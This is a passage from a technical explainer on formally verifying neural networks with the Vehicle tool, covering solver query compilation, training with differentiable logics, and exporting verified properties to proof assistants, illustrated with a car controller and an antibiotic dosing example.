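| 0 | d + 5 | d ≥ −5 |
| d + 2 | 10 | d ≤ 8 |
| d + 2 | d + 5 | always true |

The final query is −5 ≤ d ≤ 8 with f(d) < 0. These bounds match the smallest possible difference, 0 − 5, and the largest, 10 − 2.

Lifting now involves a choice. If the solver returns d = 6, then a must be between 8 and 10 inclusive, and every value in that range gives a counterexample. With a = 9, for instance, b is 3. The network's output is the same in all these cases, because its input is always 6.

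The method is correct for real numbers but not for every kind of number, because some kinds have gaps. For example, there is no whole number between 2.2 and 2.8. Floating-point numbers also have gaps, and Daggitt and colleagues list this method among the steps of their compiler that are sound only for real arithmetic.

### How constraints and queries multiply

Fourier–Motzkin elimination can produce a great many inequalities. If a variable has 10 lower limits and 10 upper limits, eliminating it replaces 20 inequalities with up to 100. If those 100 split equally between lower and upper limits on the next variable, eliminating it gives up to 2,500, and eliminating a third variable after another equal split can give more than 1.5 million. The compiler therefore looks for an equation first and uses the inequalities only if there is none.

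When one side of an "and" contains an equation for the variable, the compiler can also leave any "or" on the other side as it is. If there are only inequalities, it has to split the "or" first, because each branch may limit the variable differently.

The number of queries can grow too. Vehicle's manual lists three constructs that are likely to increase it: `if`, `and` under a `forall`, and `or` under an `exists`. The `and` is on the list because negating the property turns it into an `or`. A network violates robustness on an image if any one of nine comparisons between scores holds, so one image gives nine queries and a dataset of 500 images gives 4,500. The four comparisons in property 3 of ACAS Xu fit into one query because a violation requires all of them to hold at once.

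The query counts in these examples add up, but they multiply when the negated formula joins several "or"s with "and". If the precondition contains ten conditions of the form "A or B", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one side of each. With nine possible violations for each choice, that makes 9,216 queries.

Solvers that accept "or" can avoid much of this. The later revision of the compiler paper compares queries after splitting them, and merges two queries if they express the problem-space variables in the same way. Both of the car's queries have c = 8·X0 − 4 and p = 8·X1 − 4, so they can become one query with an "or" in it, like the one written by hand. The compiler can't merge the two halves of

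```
exists a b . g [a, b] ! 0 >= 5 or f [a + b] ! 0 >= 0
```

The two inputs of g in the left half determine a and b, while the one input of f in the right half determines only their sum. Daggitt and colleagues suspect that solvers could also reuse intermediate results between the branches of an "or", but they don't test this.

A large input causes a different problem. For example, a property might be about `f (a + k)`, where a is a quantified image and k a fixed one, both with 784 pixels. If the compiler treated every pixel as a separate variable, it would solve 784 nearly identical equations and go through the whole specification 784 times to substitute the results. Instead, it treats the image as one variable for as long as possible, solves the single equation a + k = X, substitutes once, and writes out the separate pixels at the end. For the competition's classifier with 150,528 inputs,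 this takes one pass instead of 150,528 over a specification that is itself that long.

At that point the compiler also removes duplicate network calls. In the robustness property, each comparison of two scores calls the network twice on the same image. Without this step the solver would analyse two copies, and a network with 300 ReLUs would have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states instead of 2³⁰⁰. The compiler can't detect all duplicates from the text of the specification. For example, if a query contains `f x`, `f y` and the condition `x == y`, the two calls have the same input even though they look different. The compiler therefore removes duplicates only after it has solved for x and y.

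According to its introduction, the 2024 paper will show that the algorithm scales optimally for common queries, even with more than 1,000 inputs and outputs. The paper gives good reasons to expect this for properties like robustness, but no timings or theorem about the running time. The worst cases remain exponential or worse.

### What the compiler rejects

Compilation doesn't let a solver decide more kinds of properties. Marabou accepts linear constraints and looks for one variable assignment that satisfies them, and Vehicle can only handle properties it can reduce to this form. Daggitt and colleagues state this limit and describe the benefit as readability and less manual work.

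The first kind of property that the compiler rejects is non-linear. In

```
forall a . f [a * a * a] ! 0 >= 0
```

the input equation is X0 = a³, and neither elimination method can solve it. The manual gives two shorter examples, the preconditions `x * x > 2` and `x * y > 2`. Multiplying a variable by a constant is fine.

This restriction also applies to the embedding function, which limits how far the compiler can close the embedding gap. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a range counts as linear here, and conditionals allow the function to be piecewise linear. Taking a logarithm or dividing one measurement by another is not linear, so the compiler cannot handle a network that takes the ratio of two speeds as input.

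The second kind has alternating quantifiers, where a "there exists" stands inside a "for all" or the other way round. Quantifiers side by side are allowed, because the compiler can put them in different leaves of the tree. A finite inner quantifier is allowed too. In

```
forall x . exists (i : Index 5) . f x ! i <= 1
```

the `exists` becomes an "or" of five comparisons. Negating the property turns this into an "and", and the result is a single query.

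The compiler also rejects quantifiers over functions, such as "for every function h from numbers to numbers".

### Locating the cause of a rejection

It may be hard to see why a specification is non-linear or has alternating quantifiers. Some of Vehicle's example specifications are over 300 lines long. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, start from an innocent-looking definition:

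```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x . f x == y
```

`inRange y` states that the function f takes the value y somewhere. A user can safely write `inRange 0 and inRange 1`. But `forall y . inRange y`, which states that f takes every value, has alternating quantifiers, although only the `forall` appears in that line. The other quantifier is inside `inRange`.

Searching the text for quantifiers is therefore not enough. It would also miss

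```
forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)
```

which means the same thing and contains no `exists` at all. Evaluating the specification first would reveal the alternation in both cases, but by then the name `inRange` and its place in the file are gone. Daggitt and colleagues report that the solver Z3 works this way, and that its error message says only that it doesn't support the quantifiers. Liquid Haskell and the cryptography language Cryptol avoid the problem by having no `exists`, which also makes `inRange` impossible to write.

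Their solution is to type-check the original specification a second time, with more detailed types. The type of a number also records whether the expression is constant, linear or non-linear in the quantified variables. The type of a true-or-false expression records this too, along with how the expression uses quantifiers: none, only "there exists", only "for all", both side by side, or alternating.

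Each operation has a rule for the new information. A sum of two linear expressions is linear, but their product is non-linear. A `not` exchanges "for all" and "there exists". For the example, the type checker works outwards from the innermost expression:

| Expression | Class |
| --- | --- |
| `f x == y` | no quantifiers |
| `exists x . f x == y` | only "there exists" |
| `inRange y` | only "there exists" |
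| `forall y . inRange y` | alternating |

The type checker has to justify each row, so its justification contains the whole chain from the inner quantifier to the outer one. The compiler turns this chain into an error message that gives the line and column of the `exists`, the call to `inRange` through which it reached the property, and the line and column of the `forall` with which it alternates. The user doesn't have to write extra types or know that the second check took place.

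A function `square` that returns `x * x` gives a constant when its argument is a constant and a non-linear expression when its argument is a quantified variable. The type checker leaves the argument's class open in the function's type and fills it in separately for each call, so it accepts `square 3` even if it rejects `square x` elsewhere.

The check can reject specifications unnecessarily. For example, it classifies `x * x - x * x` as non-linear, even though the expression always equals 0. Daggitt and colleagues accept this because it lets them guarantee that any specification that passes can be compiled.

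### Working around a rejection

A user can sometimes restate a rejected property. The cube example only uses a through its cube, and a³ takes every real value, so

```
forall b . f [b] ! 0 >= 0
```

says the same thing. If a originally lay between 0 and 2, then b lies between 0 and 8. But the user has now converted the limits by hand, which is the work that the compiler was supposed to take over. The method also fails if the property mentions a somewhere else, for instance by requiring the output to be at least a.

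One can also replace a non-linear precondition with a slightly wider linear one. Every x with x² > 2 satisfies x ≥ 1.414 or x ≤ −1.414, so a proof for the wider range also proves the original property. A counterexample may satisfy only the wider precondition, so one has to check it against the original.

When a property alternates quantifiers, the user can try to supply a formula for the value that is supposed to exist. For example, "for all readings there exists a correction that brings the forecast within 1.25 metres of the centre" needs no `exists` if the user gives the correction as p − 2c. For a claim like "f takes every value", there may be no simple formula.

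A property that compiles may not suit every solver. If the car's precondition also required |c − p| ≤ 1, the query would contain −0.125 ≤ X0 − X1 ≤ 0.125. This is linear, so Marabou can handle it, but the permitted inputs now form a diagonal strip instead of a rectangle, and solvers that push whole sets of inputs through the network may support only certain shapes. Daggitt and colleagues leave open how a compiler should explain such a mismatch to someone who wrote the property in metres. According to Vehicle's manual, the tool also doesn't check whether the solver supports the network's layers and activation functions, so the user must check the solver's documentation.

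## Training the network towards the specification

The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the car's queries only if the controller has the property, and a controller trained on data alone usually doesn't. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples only. A training program computes the loss on some of these examples, computes its gradient (its derivatives with respect to all the weights), changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

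For the car, one could record what the centring controller p − 2c does and train a network to imitate it. But that controller keeps all readings within 2 metres. The property also has to hold for readings between 2 and 3.25 metres, and the recordings contain none of these, so the network could return anything there. Images have the same problem, because robustness covers every image near a training image, and almost none of these are in the dataset.

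Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the problem in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and used Marabou to check whether the network kept the correct label when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. It did so for 1.5 per cent of 200 test images. A slightly larger network trained in the same way classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly. Random testing would not have revealed the fault, because over 98 per cent of the random points that Casadio and colleagues sampled near the images satisfied the robustness properties they tried.

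The usual remedy is to add a second loss that measures violations of the specification. A loss written by hand, separately from the solver's query, may describe a different property. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found such discrepancies even for simple robustness properties. Vehicle therefore generates both the loss and the queries from the car's `safe` property, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that the two agree in a general sense.

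### Training for one property and verifying another

"Robustness" has several meanings, and Casadio and colleagues found that each popular training method serves a different one:

| Training method | Property it aims at, for all inputs near x̂ |
| --- | --- |
| data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples | classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score |
| adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst input near each example | standard robustness: the output changes by at most δ |
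| Lipschitz training | Lipschitz robustness: the output changes by at most L times the change in the input |
| training with the logic DL2 | strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class is at least η |

The last property exists because picking the class with the highest score is not differentiable, so DL2 could not turn classification robustness into a useful loss. It used a fixed score threshold of 0.52 instead. If the scores are probabilities, a class that scores above 0.5 must have the highest score.

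Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other, so training for one may not help to verify the other. Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a 51 per cent chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49 per cent and makes 9 the most likely digit, the label has changed but the output barely has. If the change instead raises it to 91 per cent, the label is the same but the output has changed a lot.

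Casadio and colleagues trained networks for three of the properties and checked each network with Marabou. The table gives the percentage of Fashion-MNIST test images for which the property held:

| Property verified | Data only | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| classification robustness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
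| standard robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training with the DL2 constraint improved verified label stability by half a percentage point. One possible reason the gain was so small is that Marabou did not support softmax, the function that normally turns scores into probabilities. Casadio and colleagues replaced it with a function that limits each score to between −100 and 100. On that scale, another class can score 3 even when the correct class scores 0.52.

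The Lipschitz column shows the benefit of training for a stronger property than the one needed. With L = 10 and inputs that change by at most 0.1, Lipschitz robustness limits the change in the output to 1, whereas standard robustness in this experiment allowed a change of 10. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness never achieved it, but achieved standard robustness on every image. On a dataset of German traffic signs, Lipschitz training achieved standard robustness on 97 per cent of images, compared with 24 per cent when the network was trained for standard robustness directly.

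A constraint can also mix accuracy with robustness. If it compares the outputs near x̂ with the true label, it penalises a network that is perfectly stable around x̂ but misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing those outputs with the network's own output at x̂ instead, so that the data loss measures accuracy and the constraint loss measures only robustness.

### From a formula to a loss

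Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define a differentiable logic as a syntax for specifications together with a function that translates them into losses. DL2 was designed for machine learning. It translates a true formula to 0 and a false one to a positive number. Fuzzy logics are much older and use truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so training can minimise 1 minus the truth value. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, collect the rules for several of these logics. Here are those of DL2 and of Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic, where A and B stand for the translations of the two parts:

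| Formula | DL2 (0 is true) | Łukasiewicz (1 is true) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 1 if a ≤ b; otherwise 1 − (a − b)/(a + b), for positive a and b |
| A and B | A + B | max(A + B − 1, 0) |
| A or B | A × B | min(A + B, 1) |
| not A | no rule; rewrite the comparisons | 1 − A |
| A ⇒ B | no rule; rewrite as "(not A) or B" | min(1 − A + B, 1) |

(Affeldt and colleagues reverse DL2's signs so that larger always means truer, and their first definition of "and" and "or" repeats A where B belongs.)

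For the always-zero controller in the previous section, the readings c = 3.25 and p = −3.25 gave a forecast of 9.75 metres. The property requires the forecast to be above −1.25 and below 1.25. The first comparison holds, so its DL2 loss is 0. The second fails by 9.75 − 1.25 = 8.5, so its loss is 8.5. DL2 translates "and" as addition, so the total loss is also 8.5, which is how many metres the forecast position is outside the permitted band.

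In Łukasiewicz logic, the second comparison has a truth value of 1 − 8.5/11, or about 0.23, so the loss is about 0.77. If the controller's output falls by 1 metre, the DL2 loss also falls by 1, but the Łukasiewicz loss falls by only 0.02. When the forecast is 1 metre outside the band, the same change lowers the Łukasiewicz loss by 0.29. With this scaling of comparisons, the loss falls least per metre of correction when the controller's error is largest.

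The car's inequalities are strict, but max(a − b, 0) is 0 even when a and b are equal. DL2 therefore treats a < b as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b", and adds a small constant when they are equal. The constant marks the formula as false but doesn't affect the gradient.

DL2 handles negation as the compiler for solver queries does, by turning "not a ≤ b" into b < a. Affeldt and colleagues also give DL2 a rule for implication, which is max(B − A, 0) in terms of losses. If A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 5, then A is false, so "A ⇒ B" is true in ordinary logic, but the rule gives it a loss of 4.

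Training usually minimises a weighted sum of the data loss and the property loss. Casadio and colleagues used weights of 1 and 0.2. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) report that the weight is hard to tune and strongly affects how well the logics work.

### "For all" as a search for the worst input

The calculation above covers one pair of readings, but the property covers infinitely many. Daggitt and colleagues describe how Vehicle splits the specification into constraints on the quantified variables and constraints on the network. The training program chooses readings within the limits |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, and only the condition on the forecast becomes a loss. Without this split, the program would choose from all real numbers, and most of its choices would lie outside the limits, where the implication is trivially true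 and there is nothing to learn.

Random inputs from the permitted region may miss a rare violation, so training programs commonly search for the inputs with the highest loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights, moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, and returns it to the boundary if it has left the region.

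For the always-zero controller, suppose the search starts at c = 1 and p = 0, where the forecast is 2 and the DL2 loss is 0.75. Raising c and lowering p both increase the loss, so the search does both in steps of half a metre and reaches c = 3.25 and p = −3.25 after seven steps. This pair has the highest loss of any permitted readings, tied only with c = −3.25 and p = 3.25. Training then changes the weights to lower the loss at the pair the search found, and searches again with the new weights.

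The search can also fail. If it starts at c = 0.5 and p = 0, the forecast is 1, which satisfies the property. The DL2 loss is 0 there and at all nearby readings, so the gradient is 0 and the search never moves. About a fifth of the permitted region has this problem for the always-zero controller. As the network improves, this share grows and the remaining violations become harder to find.

### Faults in the translations

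A zero gradient on satisfied formulas is one of several weaknesses. Gödel logic, another fuzzy logic, translates "and" to the smaller of the two truth values. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, raising 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing, so training works on one condition at a time. A logic is "shadow-lifting" if improving any one part of a conjunction improves the whole. (Formally, the partial derivative with respect to each part is positive when all the parts have the same non-zero value.)

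Łukasiewicz logic fails this test in a different way. Its "and" maps 0.4 and 0.5 to 0 because their sum is below 1, and a small improvement in either leaves the result at 0. Its "or" can also give a false formula a loss of zero. The comparisons 3 ≤ 1 and 6 ≤ 2 each have the truth value 0.5, so "3 ≤ 1 or 6 ≤ 2" gets the value 1, or completely true. DL2 gives the same formula a loss of 2 × 4 = 8.

Two other properties matter if the loss is to respect ordinary logic. A conjunction is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative if the grouping of three conditions makes no difference. DL2 isn't idempotent, so a user who accidentally writes the same condition twice doubles its weight in training. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no conjunction can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. Each logic therefore gives up at least one of the three:

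| Logic | "And" | Shadow-lifting | Idempotent | Associative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel | smaller value | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | sum minus 1, at least 0 | no | no | yes |
| product | product | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | sum of losses | yes | no | yes |
| STL | weighted average | yes | yes | no |

STL here refers to the method Varnai and Dimarogonas developed for scoring formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for properties of signals over time. It takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to the conditions furthest from true.

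Affeldt and colleagues formalised these logics in Rocq, extending work they first published in 2024. They defined one syntax for all the logics and a separate translation for each, so that they could prove or refute the same property for each logic. The work exposed mistakes in earlier proofs on paper. One mistake was to assume, incorrectly, that the scaling of comparisons kept fuzzy truth values between 0 and 1. The original argument that STL is shadow-lifting was also incomplete, and repairing it required L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about limits of quotients.

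They conclude that product logic and DL2 are the most promising for combining a well-behaved algebra, shadow-lifting and a sound proof system. But neither logic gives a useful gradient on satisfied formulas, which these criteria don't cover.

### Experiments with small classifiers

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, designed a logic to fix that. Their logic, QLL, uses the whole number line, with negative numbers for true and positive ones for false. A satisfied comparison such as 1 ≤ 1.25 has the value −0.25 instead of 0, so the value still shows how close it is to failing. "And" is a smooth version of the maximum:

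(1/k) · log(exp(kA) + exp(kB))

For A = 1, B = 3 and k = 1, this is about 3.13. The worse condition gets 88 per cent of the gradient and the other gets 12 per cent. As k grows, the result approaches the exact maximum. However, QLL is not quite idempotent, and its values match ordinary truth and falsity only in the limit. Its "or" is a smooth minimum, and for k = 5 it combines two slightly false conditions, each with the value 0.1, into −0.04, which counts as true.

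They compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics on small image classifiers, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They used the same training settings for every logic, and the program set the weight of the property loss automatically from the sizes of the two gradients. They ran a PGD attack on each trained network and then used Marabou, through Vehicle, for verification, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Training took about four days of computing time and verification almost nine.

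The first property below, on Fashion-MNIST, requires the correct class to score at least as high as every class in the opposite group, where the groups are clothing and footwear. The second is classification robustness on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Pixels can change by up to 0.1 for the first property and 0.2 for the second. All figures are average percentages, and QLL uses k = 5.

| Property | Logic | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Verified | Undecided |
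| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clothing and footwear | none | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| classification robustness | none | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

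The attack column can be very misleading because each attack used the loss that had trained the network, so faults in the loss affected both training and testing. The exceptions were the networks trained without a logic, which faced an attack based on QLL. Gödel logic looks best on the digits under its own attack, yet Marabou verified none of the images. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the Gödel networks with the QLL loss instead, the share of images without a known violation fell from 94.7 to 0.3 per cent, which shows that the Gödel attack had missed violations.

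QLL's gain on these two properties is large, but the results vary a lot. On the digits, the verified share of 46.0 per cent has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five seeds, and Marabou left many images undecided. The paper claims that QLL consistently outperforms the other logics, but its results don't fully support this. On a constraint about photographs of dice, which forbids a network from predicting two opposite faces at once, the verified share was 73.5 per cent with STL and 69.7 per cent with QLL when both logics' parameters were set to 5. For strong classification robustness the two logics gave identical results, as expected, because the property is a single comparison with no "and" or "or".

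On a stricter dice constraint, which requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, the verification rate was at most 14.7 per cent, whichever logic was used in training. Training with DL2 or any of the four fuzzy logics gave slightly worse results than training without a logic, though the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The dataset has only 340 photographs. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as "purely demonstrative" and cannot yet fully explain why QLL works better.

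Their results also support training with a margin. When they verified the clothing networks for pixel changes half as large as those used in training, the verified share for DL2 rose from 31.0 to 85.6 per cent. The share for networks trained without any logic also rose, from 19.0 to 54.0 per cent, because the property is easier to satisfy over a smaller range. For the car, one could train with a bound of 1 metre on the forecast and verify the required bound of 1.25 metres.

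Training for a property can reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, adversarial training reduced it the most, from 92.4 to 83.5 per cent on the traffic signs. Networks trained with their logical constraints stayed between 91.9 and 93.3 per cent. In the experiments with QLL, accuracy fell by about two percentage points on clothing and footwear and by less on the digits.

Vehicle users can't simply switch to the logic that performed best in these experiments. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues listed Vehicle's available logics as DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. Flinkow and colleagues trained their networks in a separate PyTorch framework, which suggests that they had to write each constraint again for Vehicle.

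### Training on proven bounds

PGD finds a bad input but may miss a worse one. Certified training avoids this by minimising a proven upper bound on the violation. A simple version, interval bound propagation, passes a whole range of inputs through the layers, as the approximate solvers in the first section do, and computes the loss from the resulting bounds. If that loss reaches 0, every input in the range satisfies the property.

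Training with interval bounds can make a property provable, but it may do so by changing a network that was already correct. The two-ReLU network that computes |x| is an example. As in the first section, intervals only show that its output is at most 2 for x between −1 and 1. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, this bound exceeds the limit by 0.5, so training will change the network even though its output never exceeds 1. Multiplying both hidden weights by 0.75 limits each ReLU's contribution to 0.75. The intervals then prove the property, but the network computes 0.75 · |x| instead of |x|.

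According to Cordeiro and colleagues, such methods give stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but usually support few kinds of property. The car's property is hard to handle with intervals because it relates the output to the inputs. Over the whole permitted region, the centring controller's output lies between −9.75 and 9.75, and so does 2c − p. Their sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both depend on the same readings, so it allows any sum from −19.5 to 19.5.

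Dividing the region into smaller squares helps. In a square with sides of w metres, the interval bound on the size of the sum is 3w, which is below 1.25 if each side of the region is divided into at least 16 parts. With two readings, this takes only 256 squares, but for an image of 784 pixels, even halving each pixel's range would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Bounds that track how the output depends on the inputs can avoid this problem, but they take more computation.

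Neither kind of training removes the need to verify the network afterwards. Daggitt and colleagues state that a differentiable logic doesn't guarantee the property, and that how to guarantee it through training is an open problem. The average loss can be low even when one pair of readings violates the property, and a loss of 0 at the worst point found doesn't rule out violations at points the search missed. Certified training can produce a proof for the ranges it covers, but only if someone computes the bounds again for the final weights, which is itself a form of verification. If those bounds are too loose to prove the property, a complete solver may still be able to determine whether it holds.

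When the solver finds a counterexample, the engineer can add it to the training examples and train again. The new network may satisfy the specification on that pair of readings but violate it on another, so the solver has to repeat every query, including those the previous network passed.

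## Carrying the verified property into a proof about the whole system

Once Marabou finds both of the car's queries unsatisfiable, the controller has the solution property Φ. The Agda proof that the car stays on the road needs Φ in its inductive step, but Agda has no access to Marabou's result. Vehicle therefore generates the Agda file from the same specification that it compiled for Marabou. If someone typed the inequality into Agda as an assumption instead, nothing would reveal a typing error or a later change to the network. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle's Agda export to three more proof assistants and used it in a proof about a medical device.

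### The network as an opaque function

The exported file repeats the definitions of `normalise`, `safeInput` and `safeOutput` in the syntax of the proof assistant. In the version for Rocq, two further lines introduce the network and its property:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The first line declares a function's name and type but doesn't define it. The second is an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The controller's 20,000 nodes stay in the ONNX file.

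Because `safeOutput` applies the controller to `normalise x`, the axiom states Φ in metres, and the user writing the proof never sees 0.90625. (The specification in the main text of the 2026 paper omits `normalise`, but the exported files in the appendix include it.) To finish the proof, the user defines h from the earlier derivation as the function that puts two readings into a vector, rescales them and returns the controller's output. The axiom then gives |h(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 1.25, and the induction covers journeys of any length.

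A false axiom is dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction. With a sensor error of up to 0.7 metres, for example, the derivation led to a bound of −0.1, which no function can meet. If an axiom stated that the network met this bound, Rocq would accept proofs that 0 = 1 and that any car is safe. A solver would find a counterexample to such a property for every network, so the danger comes from hand-edited files and from faults in the solver or the compiler.

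For Isabelle/HOL, Vehicle instead generates a locale, a named context with its own parameters and assumptions. The controller is a parameter and `safe` is an assumption about it. A theorem proved in the locale therefore has the form "if the controller satisfies `safe`, the car stays on the road". An assumption that no controller could satisfy would make this theorem useless but would not affect anything outside the locale.

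### Tying the proof to the network file

In the Agda version, the property has a definition:

```
abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "..." }
```

`checkSpecification` is a macro, a small program that Agda runs while it checks the file. Running Marabou at every check would be too slow, because people who work in Agda often recheck their file several times a minute. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues measured about 20 seconds for the car's two queries on an ordinary laptop, and large networks can take hours or days.

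The macro therefore relies on a proof cache, which Vehicle writes to disk during verification. As Daggitt and colleagues described in 2025, the cache contains the tree of queries, the answer to each query, and the location and hash of every network and dataset. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. When Agda checks `safe`, Vehicle recomputes the ONNX file's hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match and the cache records the property as verified, Agda accepts `safe`. Otherwise the check fails.

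Retraining the controller therefore breaks the proof until someone verifies the new network. If the new network passes, the proof works again without any changes to the Agda code.

In 2022 this protection didn't detect edits to the generated Agda file. Someone could change 5/4 to 1/4 in the definition of `SafeOutput`, which would then state that the controller keeps the forecast within 0.25 metres of the centre. The network file would be unchanged, so its hash would still match and Agda would accept a claim that nobody had verified. Vehicle also stored a hash of the generated Agda file, but it couldn't find the file to compare because an Agda macro can't determine which file it is running in. The exported files begin with a warning not to edit them by hand.

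### Truth values and propositions

Vehicle has one type, `Bool`, for everything that is true or false. Proof assistants like Agda and Rocq separate Booleans, which the computer can evaluate, from propositions, which someone has to prove. For example, 3 ≤ 5 can be a Boolean, but "for all x, f(x) ≥ 0", where f is the network, has to be a proposition. A proof assistant can't evaluate that statement by trying every x, and it has no definition of f to compute with.

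The export has to choose the right kind for each expression, and the same definition may need both. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with the following specification:

```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

calc : Real -> Real
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

No single Agda function can serve as `neg` in both `calc` and `safe`. In `calc`, the computer has to evaluate `neg (x <= 0)` to choose a branch of the `if`, so `neg` must return a Boolean, but in `safe` it applies to a statement about all x and must return a proposition.

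The 2022 version of Vehicle left part of this problem to the user, who had to give a quantified property the type `Prop` instead of `Bool`. Daggitt and colleagues later removed `Prop` from the language because machine-learning users may not know the distinction. The compiler now works it out by type-checking the specification a second time, as it also does to detect non-linear expressions:

1. It replaces `Bool` and operations such as `not` with versions that can stand for either kind.
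2. In the definition of `neg`, nothing determines the kind, so the compiler leaves it open.
3. In `calc`, the condition of an `if` has to be a Boolean. In `safe`, a `forall` always produces a proposition. These two rules settle the kind for each use of `neg`.
4. The compiler makes a separate copy of `neg` for each kind, and the Agda file contains `negBool` and `negProp`.

Vehicle can't export an `if` whose condition contains a quantifier, because the condition has to be a Boolean and the quantifier produces a proposition. The compiler for solver queries can handle `if (forall a . f [a] ! 0 >= 1) then 0 else 1`, so a user can verify some properties that Vehicle can't export.

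### Four proof assistants

Adding support for a proof assistant to Vehicle requires a library for that proof assistant with the definitions it lacks, usually those for tensors. It also requires a function in Vehicle's compiler that prints the specification in the proof assistant's syntax.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dependent types | yes | yes | no | no |
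| type used for `Real` | rational numbers | real numbers | real numbers | real numbers |
| form of the property | definition by a macro | axiom | assumption of a locale | axiom |
| tensor library, lines of code | 192, new | 939, new | 783, already available | 1,055, new |
| other library code, lines | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| code in Vehicle's compiler, lines | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| proof cache | yes | yes | no | no |

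By comparison, the parts of Vehicle that connect it to training software and solvers take up 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 lines of Python. Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four systems that the car never leaves the road.

The cache row is uncertain for Rocq. The paper lists cache support, but the printed Rocq file contains a plain axiom and no call to Vehicle. Vehicle may check the hashes only when it exports the file, in which case Rocq would not detect later changes to the network. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the user has to make sure that the file still describes the current network.

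Agda's standard library has no real number type, so the export uses rational numbers. This is sound for a ReLU network with rational weights, because it returns a rational number for every rational input. A network that uses tanh returns irrational numbers, so it doesn't fit the exported type.

An ordinary type in Isabelle/HOL can't include a tensor's shape. The existing tensor library checks shapes only when it evaluates an operation, and adding tensors of different shapes gives the value `undefined`. Vehicle's type checker has already ruled out such operations in the specification. To preserve the shapes of the network's input and output, the export defines a new Isabelle type for each, such as "all tensors of shape 2".

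In Imandra every proposition is an executable Boolean function, so the problem with `neg` doesn't arise. But Imandra has no library for exponentials, logarithms or derivatives, and the medical case depends on all three.

### Dosing an antibiotic

The car moves in discrete steps. Daggitt and colleagues also wanted an example in which the system changes continuously, so they modelled a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from five measurements, and the property covers these ranges:

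| Measurement | Range |
| --- | --- |
| concentration of the drug | 0 to 30 |
| temperature | 36.5 to 40 |
| white blood cell count | 7.5 to 20 |
| age | 18 to 89 |
| weight | 50 to 100 |

The upper limit of 30 is the highest safe concentration. The specification gives no units.

The body absorbs each dose and then eliminates it. In the model, a dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

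C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑ·t) − exp(−kₐ·t))

Here kₐ is the rate of absorption, kₑ the rate of elimination and V the volume of blood. The exported file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10. (The example command in the paper has the two rates the other way round.) The concentration rises to a peak at

t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

which is about 0.25 for these values, and falls from then on. The device gives a dose every 2 units of time, and the total concentration is the sum of the curves for all doses so far.

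The system property Ψ is that the total never exceeds 30, at any time and after any number of doses. To derive the solution property, suppose the concentration is c when the next dose is due. All earlier doses are past their peaks, so together they will never contribute more than c again. The new dose contributes at most its own peak. It is therefore enough that

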